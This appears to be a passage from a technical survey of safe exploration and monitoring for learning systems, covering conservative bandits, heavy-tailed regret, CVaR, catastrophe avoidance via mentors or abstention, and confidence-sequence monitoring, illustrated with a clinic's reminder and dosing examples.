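In the worst case, the random part does harm in proportion to S, a known limit on how strongly the reward can depend on the action. The blend is safe if ρ is at most αV₀/(S + V₀). With α = 0.1, V₀ = 0.70 and S = 1, that is about 0.04, so the system can move only about 4% of the way from the baseline. Small steps are still informative because the model is linear, so the effect of a large change can be estimated from the effect of a small one. Once the system has explored enough in every direction, it chooses freely among the actions whose lower limits meet the constraint. The number of rounds it spends on blends grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

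The guarantee concerns expected rewards, so an individual patient can still react badly in a trial run this way. Moradipari and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that such a trial "does not cause harm to any single patient's health". The guarantee also depends on expected reward changing in a straight line with dose. If a drug becomes toxic above a certain dose, results from slightly raised doses won't show it, and the computed limits for high doses will be wrong.

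*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) extends the method to a network of sites that all take the same action and share results with their neighbours. With N sites, regret falls in proportion to 1/√N. However, the constraint applies to the average over the network, so an action with a value of 0.90 at one clinic and 0.50 at another is assessed at 0.70, even though its value at the second clinic is far below the floor. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the constraint to learning several related tasks together. Both papers assume that the system knows the baseline's expected reward in every round.

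For treatments with several steps, a limit on each decision can be stricter than necessary. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which may briefly use a lot of energy as long as it doesn't empty its battery. The paper sets a floor for each whole episode, in linear models where the number of possible situations can be enormous. The floor can apply to a different quantity from the one the system maximises, such as side effects instead of recovery.

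Their algorithm starts from a policy known to be safe by some margin ξ. It uses this policy only while the estimate of the policy's value is too uncertain, and the number of such episodes grows logarithmically. After that, policies close to the safe one are provably safe too, and the system can gradually explore further from it. The regret is of order √(d⁵H⁸T)/ξ, where d is the number of features, so halving the margin doubles the regret. StepMix avoids the 1/ξ multiplier because its floor applies to the same quantity that it maximises, so a policy that approaches the best one also moves away from the floor. When the constraint is on side effects instead, the best acceptable policy may be right at the limit. It is not known whether any algorithm can avoid the multiplier for this more general kind of floor.

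The bound mainly proves that the task is possible. With 10 features, 5 visits and a margin of 0.25, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is no tighter than the obvious maximum loss until about 25 billion patients.

### Where a safe baseline comes from

All these guarantees need a safe fallback. The clinic has used its old reminder for years, so it has good reason to trust the figure of 0.70. But if the success rate has slipped to 0.63 since the clinic last measured it, a lottery that gives one patient in six a policy worth 0.40 would have a value of 0.59. That is well below the floor, and even sending everyone the old reminder wouldn't meet it.

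Uncertainty about the baseline is easier to handle if the system takes it into account from the start. Wu and colleagues show that learning the baseline's value as the system runs does not change the order of their regret bound. Li and colleagues learn the baseline policy itself from old records. They require a number of records of order H⁵SA divided by the square of half the margin, which is about 8 million past patients for the hospital with 5 visits and a margin of 0.25. In their small simulations, 5,000 to 8,000 records were enough.

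Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, shows that a careless comparison with an uncertain baseline can block learning altogether. Suppose the baseline's value is somewhere between 0.60 and 0.80, and the system is considering an action identical to the baseline. A cautious test compares the action's lowest possible value, 0.60, with 90% of the baseline's highest, 0.72, and finds a shortfall of 0.12. This counts the same uncertainty twice. The action and the baseline have the same value, so the action exceeds 90% of the baseline by at least 10% of 0.60, or 0.06. In simulations with 200 rounds per run and varied past data, computing the difference directly reduced the use of the baseline from 88% of rounds to 19%.

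When the past data came only from the baseline, the same change barely helped. The system still fell back to the baseline in 92% of rounds because the budget kept its early, pessimistic estimates. Recalculating the whole record with the latest data cut this to 12%. Conservative UCB already recalculates this way. In the clinic example, counting each use of the new wording at the lower limit calculated at the time, without updating it later, would have raised the number of old reminders from 135 to about 430.

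Falling back on the baseline can also stop the learning, because it produces no information about other options. The problem is worst for systems that learn from people's preferences between two options, since comparing the baseline with itself gives a random result. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) therefore pairs the baseline with whichever promising option would be most informative. Its cumulative constraint counts only the better of the two options shown, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe. This is reasonable for search results, where the user can ignore the worse option, but it wouldn't work for anything the user has to take or undergo.

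Without a known safe policy, current methods limit the harm done while learning but don't rule it out. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add up every shortfall below the floor without letting good episodes cancel bad ones, because in settings such as automated anaesthesia a few severe lapses may be irreversible. Their algorithm sets its target above the floor and lowers the target as its estimates improve. The total shortfall stays nearly constant however long the system runs, but regret over T episodes grows like T^(5/6) instead of √T. Halving the average regret per episode therefore takes 64 times as many episodes, instead of four times as many.

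*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total violation over individual decisions, assuming only that some safe policy exists. This total grows like √T in the worst case, but only as a power of log T if every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount. In both papers, the system learns where the floor is from the patients who fall below it.

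Cheng's method is stricter when there is no safe fallback. If no action has a lower limit that satisfies the budget, and the baseline doesn't either, the system has to stop.

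## Rare bad runs and irreversible harm

Every guarantee so far either describes an average over possible runs or allows some probability of failure. Good runs can offset bad ones in an average, but the clinic will have only one run. A guarantee that allows a 5% probability of failure doesn't limit how bad those failures can be.

Suppose a clinic can choose between two learning systems for its 10,000 patients. The steady one always averages a success rate of 0.74. The risky one averages 0.78 in 95% of runs and 0.10 in the rest, so its mean is 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.746. The risky system has the better mean, but compared with the steady one it gives the clinic a 95% chance of 400 more successes and a 5% chance of 6,400 fewer. A single clinic can't spread that risk, but a health service with 400 independent clinics could reasonably accept it. The service would gain about 24,000 successes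 in total, and it could step in at the 20 or so clinics where things went wrong.

A bound with a failure probability doesn't help the clinic choose either. The risky system averages at least 0.78 with a failure probability of 0.05, and that bound would hold whether its bad runs averaged 0.77 or zero.

### How early bad luck ruins a run

Much of the theory of learning systems aims to make the expected regret as small as possible. Suppose the clinic's system has two options, the old reminder with a success rate of 0.70 and a new wording with 0.80, and has to learn both rates. A result by Lai and Robbins from 1985 gives the smallest number of times that a sensible algorithm must use the worse option on average. In the long run it is ln(T)/d, where d measures how much evidence each use provides:

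d = 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.80) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.028

For 10,000 patients, the minimum is about 327 uses of the old reminder and 33 lost successes. Some popular algorithms achieve this minimum, including KL-UCB (a refined version of UCB) and Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best.

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that every algorithm with this optimal average has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are not very rare. For outcomes that vary continuously, such as blood pressure, they show that

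P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for large x up to a fixed share of T. The approximation ignores constant factors. A loss ten times as large is therefore only about ten times less likely. No algorithm with such a low average could have a much heavier tail, because the large losses alone would then push the average up. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) had also warned that, for well-known algorithms, the probability of a regret proportional to T shrinks only like a power of 1/T.

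The cause is bad luck with the best option early in the run. If the new wording has failed n times and never succeeded, KL-UCB gives it an upper bound of about 1 − t^(−1/n) when patient t arrives. Ignoring the old reminder's own small bonus, the system tries the new wording again once this bound exceeds 0.70, at around patient 3.33ⁿ. If the new wording keeps failing, the system tries it on roughly patients 1, 3, 11, 37, 123, 412, 1,372 and 4,572. After the eighth failure, the next attempt would come after patient 15,000, so nearly all of the clinic's 10,000 patients get the old reminder. The probability of eight failures in a row is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000.

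That probability is tiny, but it shrinks slowly as the run gets longer. The number of failures needed to keep the new wording out of use grows only with the logarithm of T, and each failure multiplies the probability by 0.2, so the probability falls as a power of T, here T^(−1.34). The opposite mistake, greatly overrating the old reminder, would need thousands of patients with unusually good results, because the system keeps using that reminder and correcting its estimate, so the probability of this mistake shrinks exponentially.

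Fan and Glynn also prove that in runs with large regret, the observed success rates of the worse options are still accurate. In such a run, a certificate's limit on the gap may be wrong because it relies on the estimate for the best option. But an interval for the option in use is based on plenty of data, so the clinic can still compare the current value with its floor.

A bad run in this clinic also does limited damage, because everyone gets the old reminder, which is above the floor. The system would get stuck on a third, worse option only if it had bad luck with both better ones, and for continuous outcomes the probability of that falls like 1/x² instead of 1/x. Including a trusted baseline among the options therefore gives some protection against much worse runs.

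### When results come in streaks

The 1 in 390,000 figure assumes results are independent. Fan and Glynn also consider the case where one failure of an option makes another failure of that option more likely. The table uses their exponents for options worth 0.80 and 0.70. The last column raises 10,000 to each exponent and ignores constant factors, so it shows only rough orders of magnitude.

| Chance that the better option succeeds right after a failure | Exponent | Chance of missing it for most of 10,000 patients |
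|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (independent) | −1.34 | 1 in 230,000 |
| 0.70 | −1.00 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.60 | −0.76 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.50 | −0.58 | 1 in 210 |

The better option succeeds 80% of the time overall in every row. Streaks could easily occur in a clinic, for example if the first few patients to get the new wording come in a week when the pharmacy is short of stock. But the model links consecutive uses of the same wording however far apart they are. A shortage that affects patient 11 has probably ended by patient 412, so the lower rows are likely to overstate the risk for this clinic.

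Underestimating how much outcomes vary has a similar effect. If outcomes are normally distributed with twice the variance KL-UCB assumes, the exponent changes from −1 to −0.5. Expected regret then grows roughly like √T instead of logarithmically, as intended.

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. Their modified KL-UCB multiplies the exploration term by 1 + b, which multiplies the exponent by the same factor. With b = 1, the exponent in the worst row of the table goes from −0.58 to −1.16, and the chance of a bad run falls from about 1 in 210 to about 1 in 44,000. In a typical run, the system then uses the old reminder about 654 times instead of 327 and loses another 33 successes.

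The extra exploration protects against a rare bad run, but here it loses more successes on average than it saves. A run that misses the better wording loses about 1,000 successes, so a 1-in-210 chance of such a run means an average loss of about 5. A clinic that cares only about its average number of successes should keep the original algorithm. The extra exploration makes sense for an organisation that would find one very bad run hard to survive, or that doubts whether its results are independent.

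Fan and Glynn prove that algorithms with logarithmic expected regret must accept some additional expected regret to get lighter tails. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) finds the same trade-off more generally. It also shows that knowing the length of the run in advance can help, which is an advantage for a clinic that has planned for exactly 10,000 patients.

*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the theory to outcomes that don't follow a simple formula such as the normal distribution. The work is motivated by clinical trials, where a large regret can mean that many patients got the worse treatment. For a generalised version of KL-UCB, the paper proves that the probability of using the second-best option more than x times falls at least about as fast as 1/x. This result covers any outcome within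 known limits and some outcomes with occasional extreme values. If the outcome can take only a known, finite set of values, such as a symptom score from 1 to 5, the paper gives the exact exponent for this decline. For the broader classes, a gap remains between the proven upper bound and the known lower bound.

These exponents describe the limit of very long runs and omit the constants, so the clinic could not write any of them into a contract as a failure probability. They are still useful for comparing algorithms, because the exponents in Fan and Glynn's simulations, which ran for up to 10,000 rounds, were close to the predictions.

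### Averaging over the worst runs

A more direct way to account for bad runs is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss in the worst share of cases. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, define it for a loss X and a level α as

CVaR(X) = the smallest value, over all numbers η, of η + E[max(X − η, 0)]/(1 − α)

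With α = 0.95, this is the average over the worst 5% of runs, and with α = 0 it is the ordinary mean. The table compares the steady and risky systems on three measures, with losses calculated relative to the best policy's 8,000 successes.

| Measure of lost successes | Steady system | Risky system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over runs | 600 | 540 |
| Amount not exceeded in 95% of runs | 600 | 200 |
| Average in the worst 5% of runs (CVaR) | 600 | 7,000 |

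Only the last row shows the problem, and its value depends on the share of worst runs chosen. For the worst 10% of runs, the risky system's CVaR is 3,600, because half of those runs are ordinary ones that lose 200.

A bound with a failure probability can be turned into a CVaR bound if the loss has a known maximum M. Suppose the loss exceeds B with probability at most δ. Bongole and colleagues show that

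CVaR(X) ≤ B + M · δ/(1 − α)

With a regret limit of 200, δ = 0.05 and M = 8,000, the formula gives 8,200 for the worst 5% of runs, which is more than the clinic could lose. To learn anything about the worst 5%, the clinic needs a failure probability far below 5%. With δ = 0.05/8,000, the second term is only 1.

Such a small δ loosens most bounds less than its size suggests, because they depend on its logarithm. For successive elimination, it widens the interval after 1,000 trials of each wording by only about a fifth. The algorithm therefore explores more, much as in Fan and Glynn's remedy.

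Bongole and colleagues apply the conversion to an optimistic algorithm for treatments with several visits. Their bound holds for any mixture of possible problems. Its leading term grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − α), so moving from the worst 10% of runs to the worst 0.1% raises that term at most about threefold. The constants are large, as in many such theorems. For the hospital with 10 conditions, 4 actions and 5 visits, the bound for the worst 5% of runs improves on the obvious maximum only after about 20 billion patients.

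CVaR can also be applied to the worst outcomes within a run, which gives a different kind of protection. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, considers a system that tries to improve the average outcome in the worst share τ of episodes. The leading term of its regret bound grows like 1/√τ, so it is about 4.5 times as large for the worst 5% of episodes as for the average over all episodes. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) had proved this rate only for continuous outcomes, and Chen removes that condition.

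This measure is of little use for the messaging clinic. At least 20% of patients fail to collect their medicine under either wording, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all zero and the two wordings look equally good. The measure is better suited to graded outcomes, such as days in hospital. It also doesn't protect the clinic from a bad run, since the regret bound has a failure probability.

### Why trial and error can't rule out a catastrophe

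The conversion to CVaR requires a largest possible loss, M. If a single mistake can do unlimited harm, M is infinite and no failure probability above zero is small enough. The lottery used in conservative exploration has the same weakness. If an untested treatment could do as much harm as 10,000 missed collections, only one patient in 200,000 could receive it, instead of one in 14.

The low-stakes argument for relying on averages assumes that irreversible harm can't happen, and so does most of learning theory. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) lists some common forms of this assumption: actions don't affect future situations, every action is reversible, or the world resets after each episode. Under any of these, a system can try everything and recover from its mistakes.

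Suppose the clinic's system starts to recommend insulin doses, and a badly wrong dose can kill. The system can't tell from its record whether a dose it has never tried would be a great improvement or fatal. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes an extreme version called the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions has unlimited benefits and the other does unlimited harm. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so the system can only guess, and trying one to find out may cause the catastrophe. More computing power or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the data doesn't contain the missing information. It has to come from another source, such as a person who knows or an assumption about which situations are alike.

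A falling average risk offers little protection against irreversible harm. If the chance of a fatal dose is 0.01/√t for patient t, the average risk falls towards zero, as it would under a typical regret bound. But the expected number of deaths among the first 10,000 patients is still about 2, and the chance that none of them dies is only about 14%. With a million patients, that chance is practically zero.

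### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues study a system that can ask a mentor for help, for example a doctor. For each patient, it either chooses an action itself or asks. If it asks, the doctor shows what they would do, and the system does that. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe with patient t, given that none has happened so far. The system's objective is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

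which is the probability of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. The system never observes these payoffs, because in reality people find out only whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the doctor's answers.

Regret here is the logarithm of the doctor's product minus the logarithm of the system's. The aim is for this total to approach zero as deployments get longer, which is much stricter than requiring only that the average shrink. The share of patients the system has to ask about should also approach zero.

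The system can't learn anything about a patient without querying the doctor unless cases are linked in some way. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: if the doctor's action is right for one patient, using it for a similar patient raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the two patients. Their example is an X-ray: if a doctor can safely ignore a spot 3 mm wide, then a spot of 3.1 mm in the same place and of the same density is probably harmless too.

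Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of patients a system asks the doctor about approaches zero, the worst-case chance of a catastrophe approaches certainty as the run gets longer, even if the doctor never makes a mistake. They divide the range of possible patients into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and the right action in one section gives no clue about the next. A system that rarely asks has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, 1,000 sections and 100 questions, with L = 1. Each wrong action adds an average risk of only 0.00025, but about 5,000 wrong actions reduce the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to about 29%.

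The way out is to assume that the doctor follows a reasonably simple rule. More precisely, the rule has to belong to a known class that ordinary online learning could handle. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It keeps a list of rules that the doctor might be following, each with a weight, and draws one of them for each patient. Rules with higher weights are more likely to come up.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the doctor anyway and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the answer.
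3. Otherwise, it looks for a similar earlier patient for whom the doctor chose the action it is about to take. If there is none within a set distance, it asks.
4. If there is one, it takes the action without asking.

The second step limits how often the system chooses differently from the doctor, and the third limits the harm when it does. Together they make the total extra risk shrink like T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of features that describe a patient. The share of patients the system asks about shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

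| Features per patient | Share of questions with 10,000 patients | Longer run needed to halve the extra risk | Longer run needed to halve the share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 40% | 32 times | About 1,000 times |
| 5 | 66% | About 2,000 times | About 4 million times |

These rates compare deployments of different lengths, each with settings chosen for its own length, so they don't mean that the risk disappears during a single deployment. With five features, the omitted logarithm also makes the bound rise until about 60,000 patients, and only then does it start to fall. A realistic dosing system would use more than five features, so the doctor would have to answer questions about most patients for as long as the clinic exists. That may be acceptable for insulin, since a doctor already decides every dose.

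The result depends most on local generalization, and on a measure of similarity that makes it hold. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the doctor's rule is simple. In practice, local generalization could fail because the records are missing something. Two patients may match in age, weight and blood sugar while one of them has just started a drug that makes the usual dose dangerous. The system would find a close match and wouldn't ask for help. Local generalization could also fail at a sharp threshold, for example if the risk jumps once a spot is larger than 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues respond that a good measure of similarity would treat spots on either side of the threshold as very different. That is true, but the measure's designer has to know about the threshold first.

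The guarantee is also limited because it compares the system only with the doctor, who makes mistakes too. If the doctor's decisions lead to a catastrophe once in 1,000 patients, a system with no regret will cause about 10 catastrophes among 10,000 patients. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no mentor is almost always safe at a task, perhaps nobody should use AI for it.

### Abstaining instead of asking

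Sometimes a system has nobody to ask, or can't get an answer quickly enough. Liaw and Plaut consider a system that can only *commit* (follow a policy it already has) or *abstain*. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. The expected reward of committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The system learns about a case only by committing.

Each case has a distance from the most familiar one, where committing is known to be beneficial. If the expected reward of committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, then committing in a case at distance 5 has an expected reward at most 5L lower than in the familiar case, which limits the expected harm.

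Liaw and Plaut show that caution is necessary. Standard algorithms begin by trying each option once, whatever the first case looks like. If very unfamiliar cases are common enough for their average distance to be infinite, even one such attempt can have infinite expected regret.

But caution can't always succeed. Suppose every case is at distance T, with T = 10,000 and L = 1, and committing either gains 1 every time or loses 9,999 every time. A system that never commits loses 10,000 in the first situation, and a system that commits even once loses 9,999 in the second. The system can't tell from the data which situation it is in before it commits.

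The algorithm uses a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar case and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show that committing there is harmful, then abstains in that cube permanently. The average regret per case approaches zero if cases arrive independently from a fixed distribution, even when some of them are extremely unfamiliar.

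The trusted region provides nearly all the protection against a disaster. For 10,000 cases, ln T is about 9.2, so with L = 1 the harm from a single mistake is at most about nine times the largest possible benefit. Inside the region, the algorithm learns by trial and error. If committing in some cube causes an average loss of 5 and results typically vary by about 1, the algorithm makes about four harmful attempts before it stops, and it repeats them in every similar cube. With two features, the region contains about 27,000 cubes, more than the clinic has patients. Unless most patients are concentrated in a few cubes, the system would commit for nearly everyone in the region without having learned much about them.

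The mentor algorithm is much more careful in this respect. It acts without asking only if the doctor has chosen the same action for a similar patient, whereas the abstaining algorithm commits in a new cube because nothing has gone wrong there yet.

Liaw and Plaut's guarantee therefore depends on rewards changing gradually with distance. If a drug is safe up to some level of kidney function and dangerous just below it, a patient well inside the trusted region can suffer far more harm than the formula allows. The algorithm also needs the value of L to recognise a harmful cube. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that L may be unknown and that cases may drift over time.

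The trusted region also grows with the planned length of the run, from a radius of 9.2 for 10,000 cases to 13.8 for a million. The algorithm accepts larger mistakes in a longer run because the system has more time to make up for them. Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is irreparable for every run length T, because a long enough run can compensate for any finite loss. This is reasonable for financial losses that a company can earn back, but it makes no sense for a patient's death, which is no less bad if the clinic goes on to treat a million people. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future work could instead model irreversible situations.

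Finally, abstaining has to be safe. The messaging clinic can always send its old reminder, but a patient who needs insulin can't safely miss a dose. A clinic that uses the system to dose insulin still needs a doctor on call to choose the dose when the system abstains.

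## Monitoring when conditions and the system change

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that each wording or treatment keeps the same success rate. If the pharmacy shortens its opening hours or patients tire of a message, those guarantees no longer hold, so the clinic also has to watch actual results.

The success rate since the start reacts far too slowly to a drop in performance. Suppose the messaging system's current value is 0.78 for the first 8,000 patients and then drops to 0.55. This average over episodes stays above the floor of 0.65 for another 10,400 patients. The clinic has only 2,000 patients left, and the average is still 0.73 after the last of them.

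A success rate over the latest 50 patients would show a change within days, but it also varies a lot by chance. If the true rate stays at 0.70, the measured rate is below 0.65 about 22% of the time. Every monitor has to trade off false alarms against *detection delay*, the number of patients served between a drop and the alarm.

### The cost of looking repeatedly

An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen before seeing the data. If the clinic computes a 95% interval at each of five evenly spaced points, at least one of the five misses the true value in about 14% of runs. With ten intervals, this rises to 19%, and if the clinic keeps computing them indefinitely, one is certain to miss eventually.

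Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the problem with an ordinary lower limit meant to have a 10% chance of being too high. The error rate stayed within 10% at any single sample size. When they checked the limit continually up to 1,000 outcomes, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, describes how easily this happens when people compare two policies. If the intervals overlap, the analyst collects more data and checks again, so the sample size depends on the results.

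A *confidence sequence* solves this. It is a series of intervals, one computed after each outcome, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the series contains the true value. So the clinic can check the results after each patient and stop whenever it likes.

The simplest way to build one is to give each look its own share of the failure probability, as successive elimination does. With a share of δ/(n(n + 1)) at look n, the margin after n outcomes is

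√(ln(n(n + 1)/δ)/(2n))

This is wasteful, because the success rates after 500 and 501 patients are nearly the same and the method budgets for them as if they were separate chances to go wrong. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give tighter methods. One of them, stitching, divides time into periods that can each be twice as long as the one before and uses one bound per period. Fourteen periods cover 10,000 patients. For outcomes of 0 or 1, the margin is

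0.85 · √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(5.2/δ))/n)

Another method, the mixture, averages over many possible deviation sizes, and the clinic can tune it to be tightest around a chosen number of outcomes. The table uses δ = 0.05 and assumes the observed shortfall equals the true one.

| Method | Outcomes needed to detect a shortfall of 0.10 | Margin after 10,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One test planned in advance | 150 | 0.012 |
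| Mixture, tuned to about 230 outcomes | 230 | 0.017 |
| Stitching | 380 | 0.020 |
| Separate share for every look | 820 | 0.033 |

The mixture needs about 70% fewer outcomes than the simplest method, and only about 50% more than a test the clinic may check only once. The size of the shortfall affects the number of outcomes needed more than the choice between the better methods does. Halving the shortfall to 0.05 raises the requirement to 600 outcomes for the single test and about 920 for a retuned mixture.

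### Harmful and harmless changes

Many changes don't affect performance. If the clinic starts serving a student neighbourhood, its patients will be younger on average, but the messages may work as well as before. A monitor that reacts to any change in the patients would then raise a false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor the error rate itself:

1. Before deployment, the operator measures the error rate on examples not used for training and computes an upper limit for it.
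2. The operator chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
3. During use, the monitor updates a lower limit on the error rate from a confidence sequence.
4. It raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the original upper limit plus the tolerance.

The two limits share the failure probability. If no harmful change occurs, the chance of ever getting an alarm is at most δ. The operator can also use a fixed limit, which for the clinic would be a failure rate of 0.35.

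In one experiment, a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits was given distorted images in batches of 50. The monitor ran 50 times for each kind of distortion, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful. To a person, this looks like the mildest of the distortions, so an operator judging by eye would have misjudged its effect. In another experiment, a system listed several possible labels for each photograph and was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. When fog was added at three strengths, only the thickest was consistently harmful.

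These changes were sudden and applied from the start. For gradual drift, the method tests the average error rate since monitoring began. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a drift in which the share of one class rose from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 points, one every 200 examples, and the monitor consistently detected the harm. But the simulation had no long period of good performance before the drift to offset the new errors in the average. In the clinic's case, the same test would need more than 10,400 patients, because average performance since monitoring began stays above the floor until then.

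### Drops that come late in a run

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) starts with a monitor that keeps all the intervals from one confidence sequence and raises an alarm when two of them no longer overlap. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, but the detection delay grows with the length of the good record before the change, roughly as its square root once the record is long. With the tuned mixture and δ = 0.05, a drop from 0.78 to 0.55 takes about 630 patients to detect if it comes after 1,000 patients, and about 1,500 if it comes after 8,000.

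The main method adds a second confidence sequence, recomputed after each patient, that runs backwards from the newest outcome to the oldest. The forward sequence describes the early patients well, while the backward sequence better describes the recent ones. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as an interval from one sequence fails to overlap an interval from the other. With this method, the delay in detecting a drop depends on the drop's size and hardly on when it happens.

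In return, the clinic has to accept eventual false alarms. If each sequence has failure probability α, a false alarm takes at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 patients on average. Setting α to 0.00005 guarantees an average of at least about 10,000 patients. In one simulated run, the mean of a normally distributed outcome rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the method detected the change 464 observations later.

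This method compares the system with its own past, so it may detect a drop that leaves performance well above the floor. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a conversion that suits a floor better, in which a new test starts with every patient and the monitor raises an alarm when any test does. If each test has failure probability δ, false alarms are on average at least 1/δ patients apart. The table shows how the monitors respond to the drop to 0.55 after 8,000 patients. All but the first use tuned mixtures.

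| Monitor | Patients served at 0.55 before the alarm | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime average against the floor | More than 10,400 | 5% chance of ever having one |
| One forward sequence | 1,500 | 5% chance of ever having one |
| Forward and backward sequences | 150 | One per 10,000 patients on average |
| New floor test with every patient | 560 | One per 10,000 patients on average |
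| The same, with a stricter setting | 720 | 5% chance within 10,000 patients |

The forward and backward sequences are quickest because the drop to be detected is 0.23, while the shortfall in the floor tests is only 0.10. The last two rows show that the setting with far fewer false alarms takes only 160 more patients to raise an alarm, since the delay depends on the logarithm of the failure probability. That extra delay seems worth accepting for the messaging clinic. Even a delay of 150 patients is too long for insulin, and an alarm based on outcomes can't replace checking the dose before the patient gets it.

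### When the monitored system is learning

Confidence sequences remain valid even if the system changes its policy after every patient. Howard and colleagues' intervals cover the average of the expected outcomes, where each expectation is conditional on everything that happened before it. In the clinic, this is the average over all episodes so far for the included patients, so it can hide a recent drop.

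*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies how to monitor image classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to new data without knowing the right answers. The classifiers' accuracy sometimes falls to nearly zero without anyone noticing. The monitor tests the average error rate over all versions of the classifier so far, each on the data it handled, so the monitor is slow to detect a collapse that follows a long period of good accuracy.

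The monitor also has no true labels, so it counts how often the model's confidence is low. Suppose the model had low confidence but was right on 4% of the original examples, and it now has low confidence on 30%. The monitor then estimates that the error rate is at least about 26%. This bound holds if the share of examples that the model gets right with low confidence has risen by no more than the share it now gets wrong with high confidence. The condition protects against false alarms, but the monitor can still miss errors. If the model starts making wrong predictions with high confidence, the condition is easily met and the monitor raises no alarm.

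Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test the claim that the expected loss in each round, given the past, has never exceeded the limit. For the clinic, this means that no current value has been below the floor. The test works like a series of bets against that claim, in which the monitor starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by, for example, 1.26 after each failure and 0.86 after each success. At a success rate of exactly 0.65, this bet is fair (0.65 × 0.86 + 0.35 × 1.26 = 1), and above 0.65 it loses money on average. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is therefore at most 1 in 20, so the monitor can raise an alarm at 20 units with δ = 0.05.

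If the test starts just as the value drops to 0.55, the money reaches 20 after about 140 patients. If the test has already run for 8,000 patients at 0.78, the money has shrunk to almost nothing before the drop. Winning it back then takes about 25,500 patients, longer than the lifetime average takes to fall below the floor. The clinic therefore has to start new tests regularly, or the monitor has to bet little or nothing while results are good, which the method allows because each bet can depend on earlier results. An alarm shows only that the current value was too low at some point, and a learning system may have recovered by the time the alarm is raised.

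The method of Timans and colleagues can monitor many settings of a system at once, such as different thresholds for flagging a case. Its guarantee covers each setting over time, but not a rule that keeps switching to whichever setting looks best. Covering such a rule would require a correction for the chance that a setting looks best only by luck.

A clinic with two wordings can avoid part of the difficulty by monitoring each wording instead of each policy. A policy that sends the friendly wording to 90% of patients and the formal one to 10% has a value of 0.9 times the friendly wording's success rate plus 0.1 times the formal one's. If the system changes these shares, the record for each wording is still useful. Very large services can measure each version separately. For example, a version of Cursor's Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests before the next one is ready.

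For systems in between, Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, extend confidence sequences to reweighted results from earlier policies. Their methods also work when a policy's value changes over time, but the intervals then cover its average value so far. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses such results to rule out inferior policies early. It assumes that each policy's value stays fixed, though it notes that this might fail because of novelty or fatigue. Like other reweighting methods, its method needs earlier policies that chose partly at random.

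Old results are therefore most useful when only the system has changed. If the patients' responses have changed too, having many old results can hide the problem, so the clinic should rely on recent outcomes even though there are fewer of them.

### Late and missing outcomes

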